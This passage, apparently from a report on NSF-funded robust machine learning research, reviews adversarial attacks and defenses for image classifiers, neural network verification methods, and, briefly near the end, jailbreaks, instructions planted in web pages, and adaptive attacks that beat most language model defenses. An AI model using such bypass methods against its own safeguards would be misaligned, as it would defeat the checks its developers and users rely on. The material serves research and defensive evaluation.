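A third FMitF award shows why the program's name is not enough to identify research on robust machine learning. With award 2610233, NSF gave Sumit Jha at the University of Florida $197,273 to verify circuits that compute inside a memory chip. Such chips may one day run AI models, but the proof is about the circuit and would hold whether or not the chip ran a neural network.

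NSF funded plenty of neural network verification outside FMitF. Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF), one of CISE's core programs, funded Pavithra Prabhakar's work on systems controlled by neural networks. CPS-VO's *Scalable Formal Verification of ANN controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* page lists it beside CPS projects, and a reader could easily mistake it for one because only the letters "SHF" at the front of the title show which program funded it.

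CAREER awards are also easy to misattribute. An applicant competes alone, and then an ordinary program handles the award, so FMitF's rule about pairing two fields does not apply. *ThanhVu Nguyen's Annotated NSF CAREER'23 Proposal* describes one such application. Neural network verification was a completely new direction for Nguyen, who was on a third and last attempt at the award. Nguyen started writing in May and submitted in late July. NSF notified Nguyen in mid-December, and the award became official in February 2023, the same month the dedicated safety call appeared.

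Researchers could also get money for proofs about neural networks from NSF's general programs, without a special call or a partner from another field. Those programs might have funded some of the verification work in the FMitF portfolio, so crediting all this to FMitF would overstate its role.

### Writing for a security panel and a control panel

The Virginia team began its abstract by explaining that new exploits appear faster than analysts can study them, so security companies want to use machine learning for the job. The team then noted that ordinary learning algorithms were "not designed to operate in the presence of adversaries". Its examples were malware and network intrusion. Starting with machine learning as a security tool, which SaTC reviewers would recognize, was a sensible way in 2015 to introduce attacks on machine learning, a subject the solicitation left out.

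The VeHICaL abstract extends familiar control engineering questions to systems that include people, and it mentions no attacker. Seshia's team promised "provable guarantees" for these systems, covering the controller, the rules for passing control between driver and machine, the interface, and privacy. Learning appears in the second of four lines of work, between modeling and interface design, as one technique alongside verification and control.

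The two teams had related concerns, since a classifier and a semi-autonomous car can both encounter situations their designers did not foresee. Virginia's researchers described those situations as an opponent's moves, while Seshia's team described them as part of a model of the driver and the road. To fit the other's program, the Virginia team would have needed a physical system and Seshia's team would have needed a threat.

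A search for the word "safety" would miss both a $4.6 million project on self-driving vehicles and an early grant on robust classifiers, because neither abstract contains it.

The vocabulary was changing by 2018. The MIT researchers asked how machine learning would fare in settings that are "safety-sensitive or even security-critical". The abstract of award CNS-1937786, which is identical in the CPS-VO and NSF records, starts with autonomous driving and health care, then mentions malware and spam. Shouhuai Xu put "Safer AI/Machine Learning" first among the project's broader impacts. That ranking is weak evidence that the research itself had changed, because every applicant has to describe broader impacts, and safer AI was by then an obvious one to claim.

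FMitF applicants had a different problem, because they had to fill two roles, one in formal methods and one in the field where those methods would be applied. In a slide for the 2024 meeting, Cheng Tan (2024) of Northeastern University looked for partners for a project on neural networks inside computer systems. Tan listed neural network verification as the formal method and computer systems as the field. When FMitF began, machine learning was one of the fields to which formal methods were to be applied. Six years later, an applicant could treat proofs about neural networks as an established technique to apply in another field, much as Xu and Wang were doing with power grids.

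### Awards of 2025 and 2026

NSF still pays for this research, but some of the newest awards may be older grants that moved with a professor. Prabhakar's SHF project now also appears as award 2621137 at the University of New Mexico, with $105,455. The award number is from fiscal 2026, but the project is older. When a professor changes universities, NSF usually closes the old grant and issues a new one for the remaining money, so an odd, fairly small sum is often a sign of a move. Jha's $197,273 award may be another example. So may award 2620650 in Florida, a CAREER project listed at $341,006 that aims to prove properties of learned driving systems, using small race cars and a driving simulator as test beds. These three probably shouldn't be counted as new NSF funding decisions in 2026.

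One of the newer awards is a CAREER grant to Xiaorui Liu at North Carolina State University, *Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World* (award 2443182), which runs from July 2025 to June 2030. The grant totals $599,991, of which NSF had committed $331,063 by June 2026. It came through Information Integration and Informatics, a program on data and information systems, whereas the Virginia team had approached a cybersecurity program with a related subject in 2016.

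Huan Zhang at Illinois holds award 2543005, a CAREER grant of $597,023 titled *From Neural Network Verification to General SMT Solving*. SMT solvers are programs that decide whether any set of values can satisfy a mix of equations and logical rules. Engineers use them to prove, for instance, that a car cannot steer into an obstacle under the conditions they have modeled. Early neural network verifiers borrowed from these solvers, and Zhang now wants to apply techniques from neural network verification to the solvers. A second listing shows $368,343 for the same award. As in Liu's record, the larger figure is most likely the full grant and the smaller one the part that NSF has committed so far. A total that mixes the two kinds of figure will be wrong by hundreds of thousands of dollars per award.

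NSF now also funds work on language models. Award 2442716 supports defenses against attacks on them, including training methods that help a model correct itself, and ways to adapt large models without making them less reliable on unfamiliar data. Award 2527657, which is closer to traditional security, funds research on weaknesses in machine learning software that put people at risk without making the model's answers wrong.

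FMitF is nearing its end. In its last solicitation, NSF raised the limit for a research project from $750,000 to $1 million and the yearly budget from $10 million to $10.5 million. The final deadline was in February 2026. Four-year projects from that round could run until about 2030.

### Fifteen awards compared

In the table, "proposal only" marks an award that NSF made after its first dedicated AI safety call, for a proposal that predates the call. Where a row gives a cap, the amount is the most the program allowed for a project of that size.

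| Project and lead institution | Award number | Program | Dates | Amount | Predates 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST, Berkeley | 0424422 | Center grant, older than SaTC | 2005–2015 | $37.3 million | Yes |
| FORCES, Berkeley | 1239166 | CPS | 2013–2022 | $9 million | Yes |
| Hardening classifiers, Virginia | 1619098 | SaTC | 2016–2019 | $494,884 | Yes |
| VeHICaL, Berkeley | 1545126 | CPS | 2016–2022 | $4.6 million | Yes |
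| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, Penn State | 1805310 | SaTC | 2018–2023, Wisconsin part to 2026 | $9.98 million | Yes |
| Adversarially robust machine learning, MIT | – | SaTC | 2018–2021 | Cap of $500,000 | Yes |
| Resilient and transparent systems, Carnegie Mellon | – | SaTC | 2018–2022 | Cap of $1.2 million | Yes |
| AI-controlled systems, UC Irvine | 2002405 | CAREER | Number from fiscal 2020 | – | Yes |
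| Quantitative verification, UC Santa Barbara | – | FMitF | From 2021, four years | $750,000 | Yes |
| Neural networks for power grids, Drexel | 2319242, 2319243 | FMitF | Proposals due February 2023 | Cap of $750,000 | Proposal only |
| Verified AI by approximation, Stony Brook | 2237229 | CAREER | 2023–2028 | – | Proposal only |
| Robust machine learning in the open world, North Carolina State | 2443182 | CAREER | 2025–2030 | $599,991 | No |
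| Verification and general solvers, Illinois | 2543005 | CAREER | Number from fiscal 2025 | $597,023 | No |
| Systems under neural network control, New Mexico | 2621137 | SHF | Number from fiscal 2026 | $105,455 | Older project, new number |
| In-memory computing, Florida | 2610233 | FMitF | Number from fiscal 2026 | $197,273 | Possibly, under another number |

Five awards made before 2023 by the three standing programs have known totals, which add up to about $24.8 million. FORCES, VeHICaL and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning account for 95% of that. Much of the work under FORCES and VeHICaL was on other topics. Without those two awards, about $11.2 million remains, and almost nine-tenths of it is for the center, which was funded in 2018.

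The small awards that make up most of SaTC are surely underrepresented in this list because they are harder to find than large grants. Universities issue press releases about a $10 million center but seldom about a $400,000 project with two students.

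## Experiments on attacking and defending models

Ordinary training makes a model accurate on average but gives little protection against an attacker who can search for the inputs the model handles worst. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed training models to handle those inputs instead. Their formula covers both attacks and defenses, since one part of it describes the attacker's problem and the other the designer's.

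### The worst case as a training goal

The designer looks for the solution to

min over θ of E[ max over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. θ is the model's adjustable numbers. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker's change to the input is d, dᵢ is the change to the i-th number, and ε is the most that any one number can change. E means the average over the inputs and labels the model is supposed to handle. For each input, the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The designer picks the θ that makes the average of these largest losses as small as possible.

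The worst change is easy to calculate by hand for a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image a stop sign if the score is above zero. One image scores 0.5, and the absolute values of the weights sum to 3. The attacker lowers the score most by moving every input the full distance ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the score by 3ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Below that limit, no allowed change can flip it. At ε = 0.2, the score falls to −0.1.

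The sum of the weights matters because images have so many inputs. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. If each weight were 0.01 in size, the sizes would sum to about 31, and an ε of about 0.016 would flip a score of 0.5. That is roughly four steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, a change few people would notice.

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so attackers have to approximate. They compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input affects the loss, and move every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This one-step attack is exact for a linear model. In a network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back into the allowed range whenever it leaves. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD).

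Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The result is good evidence that PGD comes near the worst case, but PGD could still have missed an adversarial example with a higher loss, and only a proof can rule that out.

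### Attacks on spam filters and road signs

Almost a decade before this formula appeared, Berkeley researchers corrupted the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter whose owner periodically retrains it on new mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision* (Xi, 2021) counts the work among the earliest poisoning attacks and explains the method. The spammer sends messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. When the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and retrains on them, the filter starts blocking legitimate mail that contains the same words, so careful labeling does not prevent the attack.

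Besides the attack that made the whole filter useless, Nelson and colleagues tested a focused one that kept a victim from receiving particular emails. A company could use it to hide a competitor's bid from a customer. They also proposed two types of defense. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), included the spam filter work. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) used SpamBayes to illustrate a general classification of attacks. One of its distinctions, between attackers who influence training and attackers who only probe the finished model, is similar to one in NSF's 2019 SaTC solicitation.

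The stop sign with stickers comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). A camera's distance and angle to a sign change as the car moves, so the researchers needed one pattern that worked in all those views. They photographed signs under varied conditions and added artificial changes in brightness and position. They then searched for the pattern that most strongly pushed the classifier toward "Speed Limit 45" on average over these images. They used a mask to confine the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti, and they added a term to the formula they were optimizing to penalize colors that a printer could not reproduce.

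The researchers tested the stickers on a classifier they had trained to recognize 17 common American road signs, with 91% accuracy on ordinary test images. In stationary tests, the stickers worked from all 15 camera positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving toward it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and ran every tenth frame through the classifier. It classified the altered stop sign as Speed Limit 45 in 84.8% of the frames tested, and an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame tested. Stickers made for a second classifier worked from 80% of the stationary positions and in 87.5% of the driving frames. One sticker on a microwave oven made a widely used image classifier label the oven a phone in 90% of the tests.

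The experiment was easier than attacking a real car. The researchers knew everything about the classifiers, which they had built themselves, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the attack's success rate against the first classifier fell to about 70%, although the classifier still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. Detectors in cars also have to find the sign in a whole scene before they can label it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt and colleagues, who had shared their data with these critics, agreed that detectors were outside the scope of the experiment, and later reported that an improved version of the attack had fooled a detector called YOLO.

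### Failures that need no attacker

A driving network can also fail because the light is poor. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a tool that searches for such failures automatically. In one example, a network correctly steered left on an image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

Normally a person has to label each test image to check whether the model got it wrong. DeepXplore avoids this by comparing several networks trained for the same job. If one network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The tool uses gradients to alter an image until the networks disagree, and it keeps the image realistic by allowing only certain changes, such as changing the lighting or covering a small area.

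It also tries to activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle. Pei and colleagues measured this with "neuron coverage", the share of artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. They borrowed the idea from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Code coverage itself is almost useless for neural networks. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

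The researchers tried the tool on 15 networks, which between them handled handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes and two kinds of malicious file. It found thousands of errors, averaging about one a second on an ordinary laptop. Retraining the networks on the inputs it generated improved accuracy by up to 3%. In a separate test, the researchers mislabeled 30% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 1s, and the tool helped them identify 95.6% of the mislabeled examples.

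DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, and finding no errors does not prove that they are safe. It also relies on neuron coverage, a measure of how many neurons the tests activate. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reviewed a series of testing tools built on this measure and concluded that high coverage does not show that a set of tests is effective. Comparing networks with one another is still a useful way to find errors.

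### Two defenses from 2017

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train models as well as to attack them. At each step of training, they replaced the ordinary images with the worst versions PGD could find, then adjusted the model to classify those correctly. They tested this adversarial training on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object).

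On MNIST, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. Adversarial training was less effective on CIFAR-10, where the trained network scored 45.8% against attacks that could change pixel values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On clean images it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design.

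Robustness depended on both the attack used in training and the size of the network. When the researchers trained a network on MNIST images with large one-step changes, it learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training. The researchers concluded that robust models need more capacity, because the boundary between two classes has to curve around a region near each image instead of a single point.

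The protection also applies only to the kind of change used in training. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) raised the limit on the change from 0.3 to 0.4, and the accuracy of an MNIST model trained this way dropped to 14.84%.

Xu and colleagues wanted a defense that needed less computation and left the model unchanged. They reasoned that digital images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers hide their changes in this extra detail. Their method, feature squeezing, removes some of it by reducing the number of colors or by blurring. For example, if an MNIST image is reduced to pure black and white, raising a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect because both values round to 0.

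The system runs the model on both the original and the squeezed image and compares the two sets of probabilities. A large difference suggests an attack. Xu and colleagues set the threshold to flag no more than about 5% of the legitimate images used to tune it. Across eleven attacks, the best combinations of squeezers caught 98.15% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Detection rates for some individual attacks were much lower, such as about 21% on CIFAR-10 for the one-step attack, one of the oldest and simplest.

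Those attackers did not know about the defense. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but only on MNIST. It succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on pixel changes and 1% of the time under the usual limit of 0.3. Randomizing the cutoff between black and white reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

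Within a year, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks with stronger settings could easily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion. The 2017 detection rates had therefore depended partly on the strength of the attacks tested.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The defenses' designers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model, but had not proved it. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them because the gradient no longer led to them. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially,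 while staying within the limits that each defense's designers had set for attackers.

Some defenses process the image with a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding colors, so that attackers can't compute a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the rounding step as usual when computing the model's answer, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. Because the processed image looks much like the original, the resulting gradient is inaccurate but still good enough to guide an attack. Other defenses added random changes to each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next, and the researchers averaged over many draws. A third group of defenses passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large. For these, the researchers reformulated the problem to avoid differentiating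 through the computation.

Some defenses lost most of their reported accuracy. One team had reported 32.8% accuracy for a defense that randomly resized and padded images, and had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. A second team had combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding colors and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

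Adversarial training held up in these tests, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what Mądry and colleagues had reported. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that it was difficult to use on large photographs and gave only limited protection against other kinds of change.

The rounding trick also casts doubt on feature squeezing's best result. The adaptive attack that Xu and colleagues used had no gradient for the rounding step, so it restarted several times from random points and depended on chance to succeed. An attacker with a usable gradient would probably have succeeded more than 1% of the time.

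### How researchers test defenses now

A fixed model's accuracy under attack can only fall as attacks improve, so any reported accuracy is an upper limit on its robustness. A high figure may only mean that the attack was weak. To prove a model robust, a defender has to show that no attack works, so one successful attack is enough to refute the claim. Before 2018, many researchers had tested their defenses mainly against attacks designed for undefended models, so the accuracies they reported greatly overstated robustness.

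Athalye and colleagues asked defenders to state an exact threat model, release their code, and attack their own finished defense as someone who knew how it worked. They also listed signs of a faulty test. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so any lower success rate means the attack is broken. Mądry and colleagues had used similar reasoning to dispute an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy with pixel changes of up to 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image gray, which makes it impossible to classify.

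Another recommendation was to try several attacks on each image and count the model as correct only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but a real attacker can choose between them for each image, which reduces accuracy to zero.

The problem soon drew interest from the US intelligence community, which paid for a workshop in Berkeley in December 2018. The workshop included a session on circumventing defenses to adversarial examples, according to *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019). Defenses did not immediately improve, despite better advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, although most of the designers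 had tried to run adaptive tests. Researchers have since adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that defenders don't have to tune, as a minimum test. NSF's later preference for SaTC projects that consider adaptive attackers is consistent with these findings.

### The awards behind the experiments

The researchers credited NSF in every one of these experiments, but only some of them named a program.

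| Experiment | NSF support credited | Link to the three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter poisoning, 2008 | TRUST center | None, since TRUST predates all three |
| Feature squeezing, 2017 | 1619098 | SaTC |
| DeepXplore, 2017 | 1617670, 1563843, 1564055 | No program named |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 1553428, 1111109 | No program named |
| Altered stop signs, 2017 | 1422211, 1616575, 1646392, 1740897, 1565252 and FORCES | CPS, through FORCES |
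| Obfuscated gradients, 2018 | 1514457 | No program named |
| Stochastic Substitute Training, 2018 | 1406192, 1652698, 1700527 | SaTC, for the first award |

Adversarial training is the most important defense in the table, but the paper on it acknowledges no award from SaTC, CPS or FMitF. It does acknowledge award 1111109, whose number indicates a proposal from fiscal 2011, before SaTC accepted proposals. MIT's SaTC project on robust machine learning began more than a year after the paper appeared, so it did not fund the original result.

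Several of the grants predate the problem they helped to solve. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) presented another attack on defenses that obscure gradients, for an attacker who knows only part of the system. Its SaTC award number dates the proposal to fiscal 2014, years before those defenses existed. The award that Athalye and colleagues credited dates from fiscal 2015, so its proposal cannot have described the nine defenses either. The Virginia proposal behind feature squeezing was closer to the eventual work, but the NSF abstract did not mention squeezing images.

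NSF also shared the cost with other funders. For example, Pei and colleagues listed three Navy grants and a Google fellowship, and Xu and colleagues received money from Intel and computing credits from Amazon and Microsoft.

### Image classifiers and language models in 2025

Image classifiers have become more robust, but slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported 73.7% on CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8 steps out of 255 that Mądry and colleagues had used. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the records to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet, where the limit is smaller. The CIFAR-10 record had risen by about 30 percentage points in seven years, but ordinary models classify the same small pictures almost perfectly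 when they are not under attack.

More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would do about as well on the same images, because some attacks change a picture enough that its original label no longer fits. Some theorists had described a related limit, arguing that the geometry of image data might make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues at the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning measured that geometry in real image collections. They found that it explained only part of the failures of the best models at the time, so there was still room to build better ones.

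Language models are harder to test because text has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. An attacker can write anything, and usually wants the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Other attackers plant instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them. Without an agreed limit, two research groups can report very different success rates for the same defense.

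In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses for language models with adaptive attacks. As in 2018, most of the defenses failed. The attacks got past them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of the twelve had reported success rates near zero.

Separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs have done better. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such filters cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding about 24% to the cost of running the model. As with the image results, a better attack could raise the 4.4%, so the filters may be weaker than it suggests. The researchers therefore also paid people to try to break an early version. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all the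 forbidden test questions.

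## Proofs about neural networks

Unlike a test, a proof of robustness holds even against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds a proof when the property is true and a counterexample when it is false. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it could lead engineers to put a dangerous network on an aircraft, whereas incompleteness wastes their time.

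### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂.

A ReLU is the function max(0, z), the most common building block in the networks that researchers verify. When z is positive, the ReLU is active and returns z. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

Suppose a designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest values each quantity could have. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

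Splitting the problem at x₂ = 0 proves that y ≤ 3. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ is still at most 2, but x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. The other half is a mirror image and gives the same bound, and together the two halves cover every input.

The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic overshoots because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x₂. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. Cutting x₂ into slices of width w lowers the bound to 2 + w, so proving y ≤ 2.1 takes 20 slices, and no finite number of slices proves y ≤ 2. Slicing also takes much more computation with more inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 20 pieces makes 3.2 million boxes, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

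An exact method instead splits the problem into cases by which neurons are active. If both are active, y = 2x₁. If only h₁ is active, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only h₂ is active, y = x₁ − x₂. Each of these values is at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. The network is a linear formula within each case, so this method is complete as well as sound. But n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

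### Solving constraints case by case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of those cases. Its verifier looks for an input that breaks the property. It writes the network as a list of equations and gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. At first it allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time using the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the rest often had only one possible state.

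The researchers tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier verifiers had handled 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes in total and were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which took just under eight hours in total. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

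The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on how large a set of inputs it must cover. For one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness against changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose a puzzle requires at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ to be true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when the requirement holds and 0 when it doesn't, using only one ReLU. A network that adds up n such expressions, one for each requirement, can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

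The Reluplex method is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation was not quite sound because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Using exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. The researchers measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

Reluplex is the best-known early result in the field. Its acknowledgements do not mention NSF, and the extended version of the paper credits a grant from Intel.

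Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much it has changed since. Its main search procedure now adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints, tries to reduce that total to zero, and splits on the neuron that affects it most. Between splits, Marabou tightens the bounds on every layer. Researchers have used it to check whether users of a computing cluster could get their jobs scheduled sooner by misstating what the jobs needed. They found that the scheduler, a neural network called Decima, could not be manipulated this way for most of the job profiles they examined, but could be for some.

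Marabou can also produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. In the small network above, y = 2x₁ when both neurons are active. Doubling the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y is at most 2 and cannot exceed 3. A checker needs only the multiplier 2 to confirm this. A full certificate contains such multipliers for every case the verifier explored. Without a certificate, users would have to take a reported proof on trust, whereas they can easily test a reported counterexample by running the network.

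### Tighter bounds

In 2018, a Columbia University group that included several of DeepXplore's developers released ReluVal, which uses tighter intervals and no constraint solver. It carries formulas through the network for as long as it can. In the part of the example where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are active. Plain intervals limit each neuron to 1.5, so they limit y to 3. ReluVal would add the formulas x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which cancels x₂ and leaves 2x₁, which is at most 2. When a neuron could be either active or inactive, ReluVal falls back on plain intervals and splits the inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, it was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average.

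CROWN, which also dates from 2018, keeps formulas even for neurons in an uncertain state. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a straight line can sit on top of the ReLU:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so each neuron is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the property without any split. CROWN also needs a line below each ReLU and can choose its slope. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts those slopes to get the tightest final bound.

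Proving y ≤ 2 still requires splitting into cases, usually by branch and bound. The first split is on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, the line above h₂ already gives y ≤ 2, so that branch needs no further splitting. If h₁ is active, the bound is still 3, so h₂ is split as well, and both resulting cases give y ≤ 2. This takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound may settle a branch that contains millions of cases. β-CROWN adds a way to include each split when computing the bounds. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 160 of 200 robustness questions about image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per question.

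NNV, from Vanderbilt University, tracks whole sets of values through the network as star sets. A star set has a center, some directions and linear limits on how far a point can move in each direction. A ReLU cuts a star set in two where the ReLU's input changes sign. In the example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the square of inputs into four triangles, each with its own formula for y. If the designer had asked for y ≤ 1.5, which is false, this exact analysis would return every input that breaks the limit, which is 9/64 of the square, or about 14%.

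Exact star sets can be slow, so NNV tries coarser versions first. On one ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 contest, NNV took 98 seconds and α,β-CROWN took about 2. nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University that also uses star sets, finished in under one second, so the representation did not cause NNV's slowness.

### Certificates from random noise

All these verifiers have to analyze a network's internal connections, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

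The forerunner of this method was PixelDP, also from Columbia. It applies differential privacy, the mathematics of publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person, to the pixels of an image. In its simplest form, PixelDP adds enough noise that no allowed change to the image can raise or lower a class's average score by more than a factor of e^ε. Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee, not the limit on pixel changes. If ε = 0.5 and the average scores are 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for everything else, an attacker can lower the first only to about 0.49 and raise the second only to about 0.33, so the answer stays the same.

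In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived a tight formula for the distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, p_A is the probability that the network picks the leading class on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. An attacker who changes the image also shifts the distribution of noisy copies around it, but the old and new distributions overlap. The formula assumes that the network's mistakes lie where they help the attacker most.

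Users can't measure p_A exactly, so they estimate it from samples and accept a small chance, say one in a thousand, that the certificate is wrong. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same way, this level of confidence supports a radius of only about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

Cohen and his coauthors certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet within a distance of 0.5, on a network far larger than exact verifiers could handle at the time. This distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so changing every value by about a third of one brightness step produces a distance of 0.5. The certificate therefore covers a large change to one pixel or a minute change to all of them, but it offers little assurance against a sticker, which changes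 many pixels by large amounts.

### The annual contest

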